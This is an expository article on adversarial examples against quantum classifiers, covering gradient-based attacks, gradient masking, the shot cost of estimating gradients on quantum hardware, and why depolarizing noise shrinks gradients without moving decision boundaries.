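# Hardware noise, shot noise and gradient masking in quantum classifiers

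## Quantum classifiers, adversarial examples and masked gradients

A quantum classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as images into classes and runs at least partly on a quantum computer. Like an ordinary neural network, it can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. The attacker usually finds them by following a gradient, the derivative that shows which small change does the most harm. On a quantum computer, this gradient is hard to estimate because the machine makes errors and its output is an average over random measurement results. Some researchers have suggested that this noise makes quantum classifiers safer, but it may only make the usual attacks fail without making the classifier itself more robust.

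### From an input to a label

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where the numbers a and b are called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Measurement also destroys the original state, so estimating these probabilities requires preparing and measuring the same state many times. One run of the circuit followed by one measurement is called a shot. If 0 counts as +1 and 1 counts as −1, the average over infinitely many shots is the expectation value ⟨Z⟩ = |a|² − |b|², which lies between −1 and +1. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes.

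Most research on attacks concerns variational quantum classifiers, in which a classical computer tunes the settings of a quantum circuit. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (West, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) divides such a classifier into three parts: an encoding step that turns the data into a quantum state, layers of adjustable rotations and entangling gates that transform the state, and a measurement that produces the output.

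There are two common encodings. Angle encoding uses each feature as a rotation angle. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Lu, Duan and Deng, 2020) describes a version in which each feature x gets its own qubit, in the state cos x|0⟩ + sin x|1⟩. Amplitude encoding writes the whole normalized input into the amplitudes. It needs far fewer qubits, but preparing the state can take a circuit whose depth grows in proportion to the number of features. For example, a 16 × 16 pixel image has 256 values, which fit into the 2⁸ amplitudes of eight qubits.

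*Adversarial attacks and robustness for quantum machine learning* (Wendlinger and Tscharke, 2024), a tutorial for the software platform PennyLane, gives a complete example. Its images, also 16 × 16 pixels, show a plus sign, a minus sign or one of two sideways T-shapes. The circuit has eight qubits and 32 layers, with three rotation angles per qubit in each layer, for a total of 768. Each pixel is used for three angles, and each angle is the pixel's value times a trained weight, plus a trained offset. The expectation values ⟨Z⟩ of the first four qubits at the end of the circuit are the scores for the four classes, and the highest score decides the label. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the score of the true class falls behind the others. After four passes through 200 training images, the simulated classifier labeled 98% of the validation images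 correctly.

The smallest classifier of this kind has one feature, x, and one qubit. It encodes x as above, rotates the qubit by a trained angle θ, and outputs ⟨Z⟩ = cos(2(x + θ)). It assigns label 0 if the output is positive and label 1 if it is negative. With θ = 0, the label changes at the decision boundary x = π/4, or about 0.785.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example for an input x with correct label y is an input x + δ that the classifier mislabels, where the perturbation δ has size at most ε under a chosen norm. The maximum norm limits the change in each pixel to ε, while the Euclidean norm applies the limit to the square root of the summed squared changes. A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and ε.

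Researchers did not understand at first why such small changes mattered. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple answer for classical networks. If a model adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction moves the sum by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. In the paper's best-known example, an image network mistook a panda for a gibbon after a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

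From this reasoning they derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓL is the input gradient, its derivative with respect to the data. (Training uses the derivative with respect to the weights instead.) Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

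xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π returns the input to within the limit whenever a step leaves it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and kept reaching similar loss values. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their networks were classical, and they could compute the gradients directly.

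A third attack, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It minimizes ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f is zero or negative exactly when the classifier outputs the label the attacker wants, and c balances the two terms. They used it on defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image, so the earlier attacks had missed adversarial examples that existed. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the perturbation needed, but only a proof can give a lower bound.

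Quantum circuits do not inherently protect a classifier from adversarial examples. Wendlinger and Tscharke attacked their classifier with ten PGD steps of size 0.01, changing each pixel by at most 0.1. Accuracy on the attacked training images fell to about 10%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four classes.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker changes

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and trained parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. For randomized classical defenses, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that the white-box attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but cannot predict individual draws. The same rule carries over to a quantum classifier, where the attacker may know every gate but cannot predict the next measurement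 result. The survey *Adversarial Learning in the Quantum Era* (2026) also counts knowledge of the hardware and the training data as part of the white-box setting, so two "white-box" results may assume different attackers.

A white-box attacker, who knows the circuit, can also try to simulate it on an ordinary computer, which gives gradients without noise. This is easy for small circuits. Li, Thapa and colleagues (2026) simulated models of up to ten qubits in *When cheap gradients fail*, and they say a rational attacker would do the same instead of taking measurements.

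Black-box attackers can also get around the missing gradient by training a surrogate model on the target's outputs, attacking the surrogate, and submitting the resulting inputs to the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues did this to a classical digit classifier that a company hosted online. Although they could see only its labels, it misclassified 84% of their adversarial inputs.

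An attacker of a quantum classifier could tamper with either the classical data or the encoded quantum state. Lu and colleagues treat a change to the data as a change to the state and therefore study only the latter. Every change to the data does change the state, but some nearby states don't correspond to any permitted change in the data. For instance, with one qubit per feature, no choice of pixel values can entangle the encoded qubits. An attacker with access to the state is therefore stronger, and results for the two cases are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues use the more common setting, in which the data are classical, training is over, and the attacker perturbs one input at a time. The discussion below also assumes this setting unless stated otherwise.

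### The first demonstration

In 2020 Lu and colleagues showed how to construct adversarial examples for quantum classifiers in practice. They simulated an amplitude-encoded classifier on a classical computer and trained it to tell handwritten 1s from 9s. It labeled 98% of the test images correctly. Five steps of the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without a random start, reduced its accuracy to zero. The attacked states still resembled the originals, with an average fidelity above 0.73 (fidelity measures the overlap of two quantum states and equals 1 when they are identical).

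In the same work, Lu and colleagues also applied random depolarizing noise to each qubit of the input states, and accuracy fell only gradually, roughly in proportion to the loss of fidelity. Random disturbances rarely point in the harmful direction, so a classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise and still be easy to attack. They also crafted adversarial images against two classical networks and passed them to a quantum classifier that distinguishes four digits, whose accuracy dropped by between 24 and 40 percentage points. This attack did not use the quantum model's gradient, so noise in that gradient could not have stopped it.

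All of this work was done in simulation, with exact derivatives. Ren and colleagues later carried out the attack on a real quantum processor. West and colleagues report that in one of the tasks, accuracy was 100% on clean inputs and 25% on adversarial ones. The noise on that processor, at least, did not eliminate adversarial examples.

### Robust or masked

A classifier is robust at an input if no perturbation within the limit changes its correct prediction, and masked if such a perturbation exists but the gradient does not lead to it. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) notes that a gradient can become useless because it is too small, points in the wrong direction or is too noisy, and that a defender can cause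 this unintentionally.

Three versions of the one-qubit classifier illustrate the difference. Each receives the input x = 0.70, whose correct label is 0, and the attacker can change x by at most 0.10. The original version outputs cos 2x. The second runs the same circuit but reports only the sign of the result, +1 or −1. In the third, training has produced θ = −0.1, which moves the decision boundary from 0.785 to 0.885.

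| Version | Output at 0.70 | Slope at 0.70 | Result of FGSM | Output at 0.80 | Verdict at this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | −1.97 | Moves to 0.80, label flips | −0.03 | Vulnerable |
| Sign only | +1 | 0 | Stays at 0.70, label holds | −1 | Masked |
| Shifted boundary | 0.36 | −1.86 | Moves to 0.80, label holds | 0.17 | Robust |

FGSM fails against the second and third versions alike, and an evaluator who ran nothing else would give them the same robust accuracy. But the second has exactly the same boundary as the original, and x = 0.80 fools both. An attacker could find that point by trying a few values, or by attacking the original as a surrogate and reusing the answer. Against the third version no method works, because the interval from 0.60 to 0.80 contains nothing to find. (The shift has a price. An input of class 1 at x = 0.90 now lies only 0.015 from the boundary.)

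Goodfellow's own example is a staircase function that rounds the input to one of 255 levels per unit before the input reaches an undefended network. The network works as before, apart from the lost precision, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Replacing the jumps with short, steep ramps makes the function continuous, but a randomly chosen point will seldom land on a ramp, so the gradient is still usually zero.

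An evaluator can check every point when the input has one dimension, but not when it has 256 pixels, so people rely on gradients instead. This makes gradient masking easy to mistake for robustness. One sign of masking is that black-box attacks outperform white-box ones.

### Two kinds of noise, and the question they raise

Two kinds of noise affect a quantum classifier. Shot noise is the statistical error from estimating an expectation value with a finite number of shots. It would occur even on a perfect machine, and more shots reduce it. Device noise comes from imperfections in the physical machine. Qubits lose their state to the environment (decoherence), gates rotate by slightly wrong amounts, and the readout sometimes reports a 0 as a 1. More shots make the estimate more precise, but they do not remove the error that device noise adds to the expectation value.

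Shot noise and device noise both resemble forms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had already described in classical defenses. Shot noise makes a single gradient sample unreliable, as test-time randomness does in the case they call stochastic gradients. Device noise in a deep circuit can have an effect similar to what they call vanishing gradients, where a long computation shrinks the gradient until it is unusable.

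Noise affects the label as well as the gradient. At x = 0.80, the original one-qubit classifier returns a 1 with 51.5% probability on each shot. If it decides by majority over 100 shots, the adversarial example fools it only about 58% of the time. Because attacks near the boundary succeed only with some probability when the number of shots is finite, an evaluation has to state how many shots both the classifier and the attacker used.

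Researchers who expect noise to help have at least three mechanisms in mind. *Adversarial Learning in the Quantum Era* lists hardware noise among the possible defenses because it can obscure the gradients an attacker would exploit. Taken by itself, this describes gradient masking. West and colleagues discuss the idea that randomness could drown out the perturbation itself, which would be real robustness if it held for every perturbation within the limit. Li and colleagues argue that adversarial examples remain, but that the attacker needs shots to estimate each gradient, and the number of shots grows with the number of input features. They restrict the claim to circuits that nobody can simulate classically, since an attacker who could simulate the circuit wouldn't need the shots.

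The argument that gradients take a lot of effort to estimate is the hardest to classify. Gradient masking is distrusted because attackers of classical models kept finding easy ways around it. A gradient that is hard to estimate for physical reasons might be different, provided that attackers can't get the same result with less effort by using a surrogate model or some other method. The question for each kind of noise is therefore whether it removes adversarial examples or only makes them harder to find, and, if only harder, by how much and for which attacker.

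## How finite sampling blurs the attacker's gradient, and what a clear one costs

An attacker can need hundreds of millions of shots to get a clear gradient for an ordinary small image, and Li and colleagues regard this requirement as a built-in defense.

### From single shots to a slope

Automatic differentiation computes the derivatives of a classical network's output with respect to all its inputs in one backward pass. The computer stores the intermediate values while it calculates the output, then works backward through them with the chain rule. Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that the full gradient never takes more than about five times as much computation as the output, however many inputs there are. This is called the cheap-gradient principle. When Li and colleagues timed small image networks with 16 to 784 input pixels, the backward pass took about 5.2 times as long as the forward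 pass, with no trend in the number of pixels.

A quantum circuit offers no such shortcut, because measuring an intermediate state collapses it. Abbas, King and colleagues (2023), in *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse*, attribute the difficulty to this collapse rather than to randomness itself. They show that gradients can still be computed efficiently for a comparable classical process made of random steps, because its state can be read midway without disturbing it.

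The usual substitute is the parameter-shift rule, which obtains the slope from ordinary runs of the circuit at shifted settings. Suppose one gate rotates a qubit by an angle x. As a function of x alone, the expectation value always has the form

f(x) = A + B cos x + C sin x,

where A, B and C depend on the rest of the circuit. For any such function,

f′(x) = ½ [f(x + π/2) − f(x − π/2)].

This difference gives the exact slope despite the large shifts, although such differences are usually approximations. *Evaluating analytic gradients on quantum hardware* (2018) showed that the rule holds for every gate whose generator (the operator that determines what the gate rotates) has at most two distinct eigenvalues. *Estimating the gradient and higher-order derivatives on quantum hardware* (2020) extended it to any shift a, with 2 sin a as the divisor. A smaller shift makes the divisor smaller, which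 magnifies the noise. Researchers developed the rule for training, but it works just as well for data that enter a circuit as rotation angles.

The one-qubit classifier from the previous section rotates its qubit by 2x, so each shift is π/4 in x and the 2 cancels the factor ½. At x = 0.70 the shifted outputs are −0.985 and +0.985. Their difference is −1.97, the slope in the earlier table.

An attacker never sees these expectation values, only averages of +1s and −1s. The square of every result is 1, so a single shot has variance 1 − ⟨Z⟩², and the average of m shots has variance

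(1 − ⟨Z⟩²)/m.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many shots. In the one-qubit example the noise is tiny, since ⟨Z⟩² is 0.97 at both shifted settings. One shot at each setting gives the correct sign of the slope more than 98% of the time. FGSM needs only the sign, so shot noise gives a classifier with one input almost no protection.

The trouble starts with more inputs, because each feature needs its own pair of shifted circuits. A classifier with d features needs 2d circuits for one gradient, or more if it uses a feature several times. The 16 × 16 pixel classifier described earlier uses every pixel for three rotation angles, so one gradient takes 1,536 circuits. Ten PGD steps at 1,000 shots per circuit would take about 15 million shots. (The number of classes adds nothing here, because the same shots give the scores of all four.)

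### How far the estimate points from the true gradient

Let s be the number of shots per gradient component, counting both shifted circuits, and let v be the variance per shot, so that each estimated component has variance v/s. For a single ±1 output, v is at most 1, but it can be larger for a loss that combines several outputs.

The true gradient is a vector with d components and length g. The estimate adds an error vector to it, which has a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. An attacker who takes a step of fixed size cares only about direction, so the part at right angles does most of the damage. It has d − 1 components with variance v/s each, and its typical length is √((d − 1)v/s). Together with g, this length forms a right triangle, which gives the angle α between the estimate and the true gradient:

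cos α ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1)v / (s g²)).

For small noise the expression reduces to 1 − (d − 1)v/(2sg²), which is the form Li and colleagues use.

A hypothetical classifier with d = 12, v = 3 and g = 0.5 illustrates how quickly the gradient estimate improves with more samples. For this classifier, (d − 1)v/g² equals 132.

| Shots per component | Total shots | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 0.29 | 73° |
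| 132 | 1,584 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 8,192 | 98,304 | 0.99 | 7° |

If the decision boundary is roughly flat and lies at distance l from the input, a step of length ε crosses it only when cos α is at least l/ε. With 12 shots per component, the typical attack reaches boundaries within 0.29ε, and with 8,192 it reaches nearly all those within ε. At 12 shots, the error along the gradient is as large as the gradient, so about one in six estimates points away from the boundary.

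If the same classifier had 784 inputs, with v and g unchanged, the cosine at 132 shots per component would drop to 0.12. Restoring it to 0.71 would take about 9,400 shots per component, or 7.4 million in total. A 65-fold increase in inputs thus raises the total shots needed about 4,650-fold, because the attacker has more components to estimate and needs each one more precisely.

### The quadratic law

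Li and colleagues turn this geometry into a cost law for a one-step attack that moves the input a distance ε along the estimated gradient. They assume that the loss is linear over this distance, that the errors of the components are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, and that the noise is small compared with the gradient. An exact gradient then raises the loss by εg and a noisy one by εg cos α. The shortfall is about

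Δ ≈ ε(d − 1)v / (2sg).

To keep Δ constant as the input grows, s must grow in proportion to εd/g, and the total number of shots, ds, in proportion to εd²/g. If ε and g are fixed, the total grows as d², so doubling the number of pixels multiplies it by 4. If g is fixed but ε grows as √d, the total grows as d^2.5, and doubling the number of pixels multiplies it by 5.7. The second case suits images, because changing each of d pixels by up to κ produces a change of Euclidean length up to κ√d.

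They also derive the d² law from a different target, a 50% chance of crossing the boundary. This result holds when the boundary stays at the same fraction of ε as the dimension grows. The extra half power in d^2.5 therefore depends on the attacker's goal, because keeping the shortfall constant in absolute terms becomes a stricter demand as ε, and with it the full effect of the attack, grows.

The formal propositions for one-step attacks give shot budgets that are sufficient. For an attacker who uses the parameter-shift rule and aims for a fixed Δ, the budget from the formula above is also necessary under the stated assumptions. When Li and colleagues drop the assumption of independent errors, they find that on the order of ε²d² shots suffice, or d³ if ε grows as √d, but an attacker might succeed with fewer.

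The theory provides little guidance on attacks with many steps. The analysis models the Carlini–Wagner attack as a random walk with a downhill drift and applies an existing convergence theorem, which gives a budget that grows at least as fast as d^16. The analysis describes this budget as loose by construction and not a lower bound. An attacker doesn't need a better guarantee, because they can try the attack and see whether it works.

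### What the simulations measured

To test the law, Li and colleagues simulated classifiers with 4 to 10 qubits on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. They used seven image sizes, from 16 to 784 pixels. Each pixel set the phase of one of the 2^q basis states of q qubits, and the circuit then applied 200 trained layers. They attacked about 200 test images at each setting and increased ε in proportion to √d.

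The shortfall fell in proportion to 1/s, as predicted. The total number of shots for a fixed shortfall grew as d^3.00 on MNIST (95% confidence interval 2.91 to 3.08) and as d^3.07 on Fashion-MNIST, faster than the predicted d^2.5. The main reason is that the gradients shrank. On MNIST their length fell as d^−0.73, a roughly 17-fold drop between the smallest and largest images, while the variance per shot stayed near 3 (measured up to 121 pixels and assumed for larger images). Deep circuits are prone to such shrinkage, known as a barren plateau.

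With the gradient length factored out, the number of shots needed per component grew as d^1.46, close to the predicted d^1.5, which is good evidence for the noise formula. The cubic growth in total shots is specific to these models, and for architectures that keep their gradients from shrinking, the growth should be closer to d^2.5. The number of qubits and classes also increased with the number of pixels, so the exponent does not isolate the effect of image size. A variant that encodes the image twice had nearly the same exponent but needed twice as many circuits per gradient.

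For the 784-pixel MNIST classifier, an attack with about 7 × 10⁵ shots per gradient component came within roughly 15% of the accuracy drop that an exact gradient causes. That is about 5 × 10⁸ shots for one adversarial image. At 100 microseconds per shot, an attacker would need about 15 hours on one machine for each image, or 17 years for all 10,000 MNIST test images. Using several machines would shorten the time but not reduce the number of shots.

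The comparison with classical networks is based on how many ordinary classifications' worth of computation a gradient takes. For the quantum models, Li and colleagues count 100 shots as one classification.

| MNIST pixels | Classical network | Quantum classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.4 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 6.1 | 21 |
| 256 | 5.4 | 1,400 |
| 784 | 4.4 | 50,000 |

For the smallest images, the quantum gradient is less demanding by this measure. The main finding is the growth from row to row. The absolute numbers deserve little weight because they depend on how good the attack has to be. The last row, for example, corresponds to 5 million shots, a hundredth of the number behind the 15-hour figure, because the table allows a much larger shortfall.

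### The test on a quantum processor

Li and colleagues then ran a smaller version on ibm_boston, a 156-qubit IBM processor. The classifier had four qubits and 12 input features, the pixels of a digit image reduced to 3 × 4. They trained it in noiseless simulation, selected 100 images that it labeled correctly, and estimated the gradients on the processor with the parameter-shift rule. The attack was a single step with ε = 1.0 in the Euclidean norm. They counted it as successful if any point along the step changed the label.

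| Shots per component | Robust accuracy, simulated gradient | Robust accuracy, ibm_boston gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.3% | 42.2% |
| 2,048 | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| Exact gradient | 10.0% | not available |

The processor ran every shifted circuit once, with 8,192 shots, and the smaller shot budgets were random subsamples of these recorded results. At the full 8,192 shots, the median cosine between the measured and exact gradients was 0.98. The mean was only 0.90, because the measured gradient pointed in a badly wrong direction for a few images. These errors, which more shots would not correct, explain why the hardware attack stayed a little weaker than the simulated one at high shot budgets.

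In this test, Li and colleagues computed the label of each attacked image exactly on a classical computer, so shot noise and device noise affected only the attacker's gradient. This isolates the effect they wanted to measure, but they never tested attacked images on a classifier running on the processor. Their numbers therefore exclude any robustness that might come from noise in the classifier's own output, and the mistakes that such noise would cause on clean images.

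### A physical cost or a masked gradient

Li and colleagues distinguish shot noise from the gradient masking of classical defenses. Shot noise comes from quantum physics rather than from software, and an attacker can reduce it only by taking more shots for every gradient.

The distinction is fair, but it is about how many measurements an attack needs. The adversarial examples still exist, and according to the paper, quantum models "are not intrinsically harder to fool." In the hardware test, robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 14.0% once the attacker had 2,048 shots per component, or about 25,000 in total, which take two and a half seconds of machine time at 100 microseconds per shot. Even the attack with two shots per component, 24 in all, fooled the classifier on more than half of the images. Shot noise therefore masks the gradient by the definition in the previous section, but an attacker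 can undo the masking by taking more shots.

Fifteen hours of machine time per image would stop an attacker who wants to corrupt a whole data set, but it is more of a nuisance to one who needs a single forged image. Attackers can also avoid this requirement by simulating the circuit classically, where that is possible, or by using attacks that need no gradient from the target.

Shot noise can also help the attacker. Li and colleagues ran a five-step Carlini–Wagner attack on simulated classifiers with 16, 25, 64 and 121 pixels. In three of the four, moderate shot noise made the attack slightly stronger than an exact gradient did, lowering accuracy by a further 0.9 percentage points at 25 pixels, 0.3 at 16 and 0.13 at 121. They suggest that noise helps the attack escape shallow dips in the loss where an exact gradient would leave it stuck. The gains are larger than the statistical error, but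 the attacker still needs enough shots to get them. The most effective number of shots per gradient component and step rose from about 600 at 25 pixels to about 40,000 at 121.

### Could an attacker pay less?

So far the attacker has used the parameter-shift rule, which measures one component of the gradient at a time. Li and colleagues claim that no other unbiased method (one that is correct on average) can improve on the exponent if it works on one copy of the circuit at a time and uses no additional qubits. The claim therefore doesn't cover several known techniques.

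The simplest method is simultaneous perturbation, or SPSA. It shifts all d inputs at once, each up or down by c at random, and estimates the slope along this random direction from two circuits. The cosine between one such direction and the gradient is typically only about 1/√d, so the attacker has to average over many directions. The attacker also has to choose c to balance a bias that grows as c² against shot noise that grows as 1/c².

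In *Adaptive directional gradients for parameterised quantum circuits*, Coyle, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off for training. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the number of random directions per step doesn't change the total measurement needed to converge. Using fewer directions reduces the measurement per step, but the number of steps rises to match. Their simulations gave much better results than this. In a 60-qubit classifier with 1,770 parameters, 25 directions per step reached 76.0% accuracy, the same as exact gradients, with a fraction of the shots that the parameter-shift rule needs. A single direction per step reached only 63.8%. They attribute the savings to rough directions being good enough early in training. An attacker may be in a similar position, since crossing a nearby boundary doesn't require a precise gradient, but these experiments tested no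 attacks. Li and colleagues leave open whether SPSA could lower their exponent.

For the phase encoding in their simulations, a short calculation suggests that it could. If the attacker shifts the phase of every basis state up or down by π/4, the combined shift has only two eigenvalues, so the parameter-shift rule is exact along the whole random direction and the bias disappears. The attacker must also shift the basis states that hold no pixel. For R shots in total and a single ±1 output, the expected squared error of the gradient is at most 8d/R, compared with about d²/R when each pixel is shifted separately. For 784 pixels, this unbiased method needs roughly 100 times fewer shots to reach the same error, and it uses one copy at a time.

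Classical shadows, another excluded technique, are records of randomized measurements that can later be used to estimate many quantities. They reduce the number of different circuits needed but make each estimate noisier.

A more radical option is to store several copies of the quantum state and measure them jointly. Abbas and colleagues prove that gradients cannot, in general, be computed as efficiently as classical ones for unknown quantum states measured one copy at a time. Their proof does not extend to a white-box attacker, who knows both the circuit and its input. They also give a joint-measurement method that needs a number of copies growing only polylogarithmically with the number of gradient components. It requires a quantum memory and, in general, an exponential amount of classical computation, so it is not a practical threat today. The overview *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) still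 describes access to multiple copies as the requirement for gradients that scale like classical ones.

For ordinary single-copy methods, the claim that nothing beats the parameter-shift exponent rests on a theorem from Chinzei, Yamano and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-off between Gradient Measurement Efficiency and Expressivity in Deep Quantum Neural Networks*. Let F be the average number of gradient components that one kind of measurement can deliver together, and let X be the circuit's expressivity, the number of independent directions in which its gates can change the overall transformation. For n qubits they prove that

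X ≤ 4ⁿ/F − F.

A circuit that can produce every transformation has X = 4ⁿ − 1, which forces F = 1, so no two gradient components can share a measurement.

This theorem does not fit the attacker's problem exactly, because it concerns trainable gates, in the limit of infinitely many, whereas the attacker differentiates with respect to a fixed set of input gates. In the simulated classifiers of Li and colleagues, all the input gates commute, so their order makes no difference. Gradients are usually resource-intensive to compute, and commuting gates are the standard exception. *Backpropagation scaling in parameterised quantum circuits* (2023) used them to cut the resources needed for training by about two orders of magnitude in a 16-qubit test, and *Scalable On-Hardware Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) shifts many parameters in parallel on real processors when the circuit's structure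 allows it. The circuits in both papers also have suitable structure in their trained layers, so the methods do not carry over directly.

*Efficient Quantum Gradient and Higher-order Derivative Estimation via Generalized Hadamard Test* (Li, Dulal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does carry over. It applies the observable that would normally be measured as a gate and measures the gates' generators instead, so generators that commute can share the same shots. The paper groups terms within a single gate, but the same algebra covers a whole layer of commuting input gates.

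For the phase encoding, the method needs two circuits per output. In the first, the attacker encodes the image, runs the trained layers, rotates the readout qubit by a quarter turn about its Z axis, runs the trained layers backward and measures all the qubits. The second is the same except that the quarter turn goes the other way. The derivative with respect to pixel j is the probability of measuring basis state j in the first circuit minus that in the second, so every shot contributes to the estimate for the whole image. With R shots in total, the expected squared error of the full gradient is at most 4/R for one output, whatever the number of pixels. By this arithmetic, an attack on the 784-pixel classifier would need at most tens of thousands of shots, while the parameter-shift rule would need 5 × 10⁸.

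This is a calculation, not an experiment, and a circuit twice as long would be more affected by device noise. But the method is unbiased, uses one copy at a time and needs no extra qubits, so it meets the conditions under which Li and colleagues say the number of measurements cannot be reduced. Their quadratic law holds for the parameter-shift rule, but it does not limit every single-copy attacker for the encoding they simulated.

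Other encodings leave the attacker worse off. Only features encoded in the same layer can share shots, so the number of circuits depends on the number of encoding layers. The 12-feature classifier on ibm_boston encodes its features in three layers of four, so the exchange would reduce its 12 pairs of circuits to three pairs for each output. The total number of shots still grows as d² if the number of qubits is fixed and extra features go into new layers, but only as d if every feature gets its own qubit in a single layer. Both estimates assume that the gradient's length stays the same as the classifier grows.

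## Why depolarizing noise shrinks gradients without moving the decision boundary

The simplest model of device noise is depolarizing noise, which shrinks every gradient but, with exact probabilities, leaves the labels as they were.

### What the noise does to the class probabilities

A density matrix ρ describes a quantum state that may be partly random. For n qubits it has D = 2ⁿ rows and columns, and the completely random state is I/D, where I is the identity matrix. Global depolarizing noise replaces the state of all the qubits together with this random state, with probability p:

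N(ρ) = (1 − p)ρ + p·I/D.

Suppose the classifier has K classes, and the noise-free circuit returns class k with probability yₖ. The random state returns every class with probability 1/K, provided that each class covers an equal share of the possible measurement results. The noisy probability is therefore

ỹₖ = p/K + (1 − p)yₖ.

This formula comes from *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (Du, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020). In one of the paper's simulations, a classifier of iris flowers gave a test flower a 58.92% probability of being in class 0 without noise and 54.46% at p = 0.5, as the formula predicts. An expectation value ⟨Z⟩ is zero for the random state, so the noise multiplies it by 1 − p.

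(Papers define p in two ways. Some use it for the probability of a random X, Y or Z error on one qubit, and the factor is then 1 − 4p/3.)

Now let noise of strength pᵢ follow the i-th layer of gates. Gates cannot change the completely random state, so after two layers the register still holds a mixture of the ideal output, with weight (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and the random state. LaRose and Coyle extend this to any number of layers by induction in *Robust data encodings for quantum classifiers* (2020). The total strength after l layers is

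p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)···(1 − pₗ).

The order of the layers makes no difference. With 1% noise per layer, p is 0.28 after 32 layers and 0.87 after 200.

### Why the label survives

Let C be the class with the largest noise-free probability. Subtracting the noisy probability of any other class k from that of C cancels the p/K terms:

ỹ_C − ỹₖ = (1 − p)(y_C − yₖ).

For every p below 1, the right-hand side is positive exactly when y_C is larger than yₖ, so the noise does not change which class has the largest value. This is Lemma 1 of Du and colleagues, which generalizes LaRose and Coyle's result for two classes. *A Multi-Class SWAP-Test Classifier* (2023) gives a geometric version for a classifier that compares a predicted vector with one vector per class. The noise multiplies the predicted vector's length by 1 − p without changing its direction, so the closest class stays the same.

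The lemma holds for every input, including those an attacker has changed, so with exact probabilities the noisy and noise-free classifiers have the same adversarial examples at the same distances. Du and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, although the robustness theorem they build on this channel guarantees that the noisy and noise-free circuits give the same label.

Depolarizing noise leaves the decision boundary in place only if the random state contributes equally to both classes. Du and colleagues also discuss a kernel classifier that fails this condition. It assigns class 0 when the probability of reading 0 on all the qubits exceeds one half. That is one of D possible measurement results, so the random state contributes p/D to class 0 instead of p/2. With eight qubits and p = 0.3, an input would need a noise-free probability above 0.71 to get label 0, and above p ≈ 0.502 no input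 could get it. The noise therefore moves the boundary, making class 0 easier to attack and class 1 harder. A defender who knows p can move it back by lowering the threshold to p/D + (1 − p)/2.

The lemma also compares two versions of the same trained circuit, whereas training under noise can produce a different circuit with a different boundary. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) retrained a four-qubit classifier at each level of simulated noise, applied after every gate. Accuracy held steady, but the outputs moved closer to zero and attacks became easier.

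Some other kinds of noise also preserve labels. *Robust quantum classifier with minimal overhead* (2021) shows that random X, Y and Z errors just before the measurement multiply the expectation value by a constant, which leaves its sign unchanged as long as the constant is positive. Energy loss, by contrast, pushes qubits toward 0 and so favors one class. Real machines have several kinds of error at once. In *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* (2025), bit flips and phase flips made the measured results deviate from the pure depolarizing model.

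### A shorter gradient in the same direction

The term p/K does not depend on the input, so it drops out of the derivative:

∇ỹₖ = (1 − p)∇yₖ.

Depolarizing noise shortens the gradient of each class probability but doesn't change its direction. With two classes, the loss gradient also keeps its direction, for any loss that falls as the probability of the correct class rises. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient component, so they take the same steps with and without the noise. Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023), in *Quantum Neural Networks under Depolarization Noise*, tested both attacks in simulations with exact probabilities and found that depolarizing noise did not make multi-class classifiers more robust.

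An attack that multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size behaves differently. The example again uses the one-qubit classifier from the first section, with a start at x = 0.70, a limit of 0.10 and the boundary at 0.785. The plain gradient step in the table moves x by 0.05 times the slope.

| p | Output at 0.70 | Slope at 0.70 | FGSM reaches | Plain gradient step reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.170 | −1.97 | 0.80 | 0.799 |
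| 0.5 | 0.085 | −0.99 | 0.80 | 0.749 |
| 0.9 | 0.017 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.710 |

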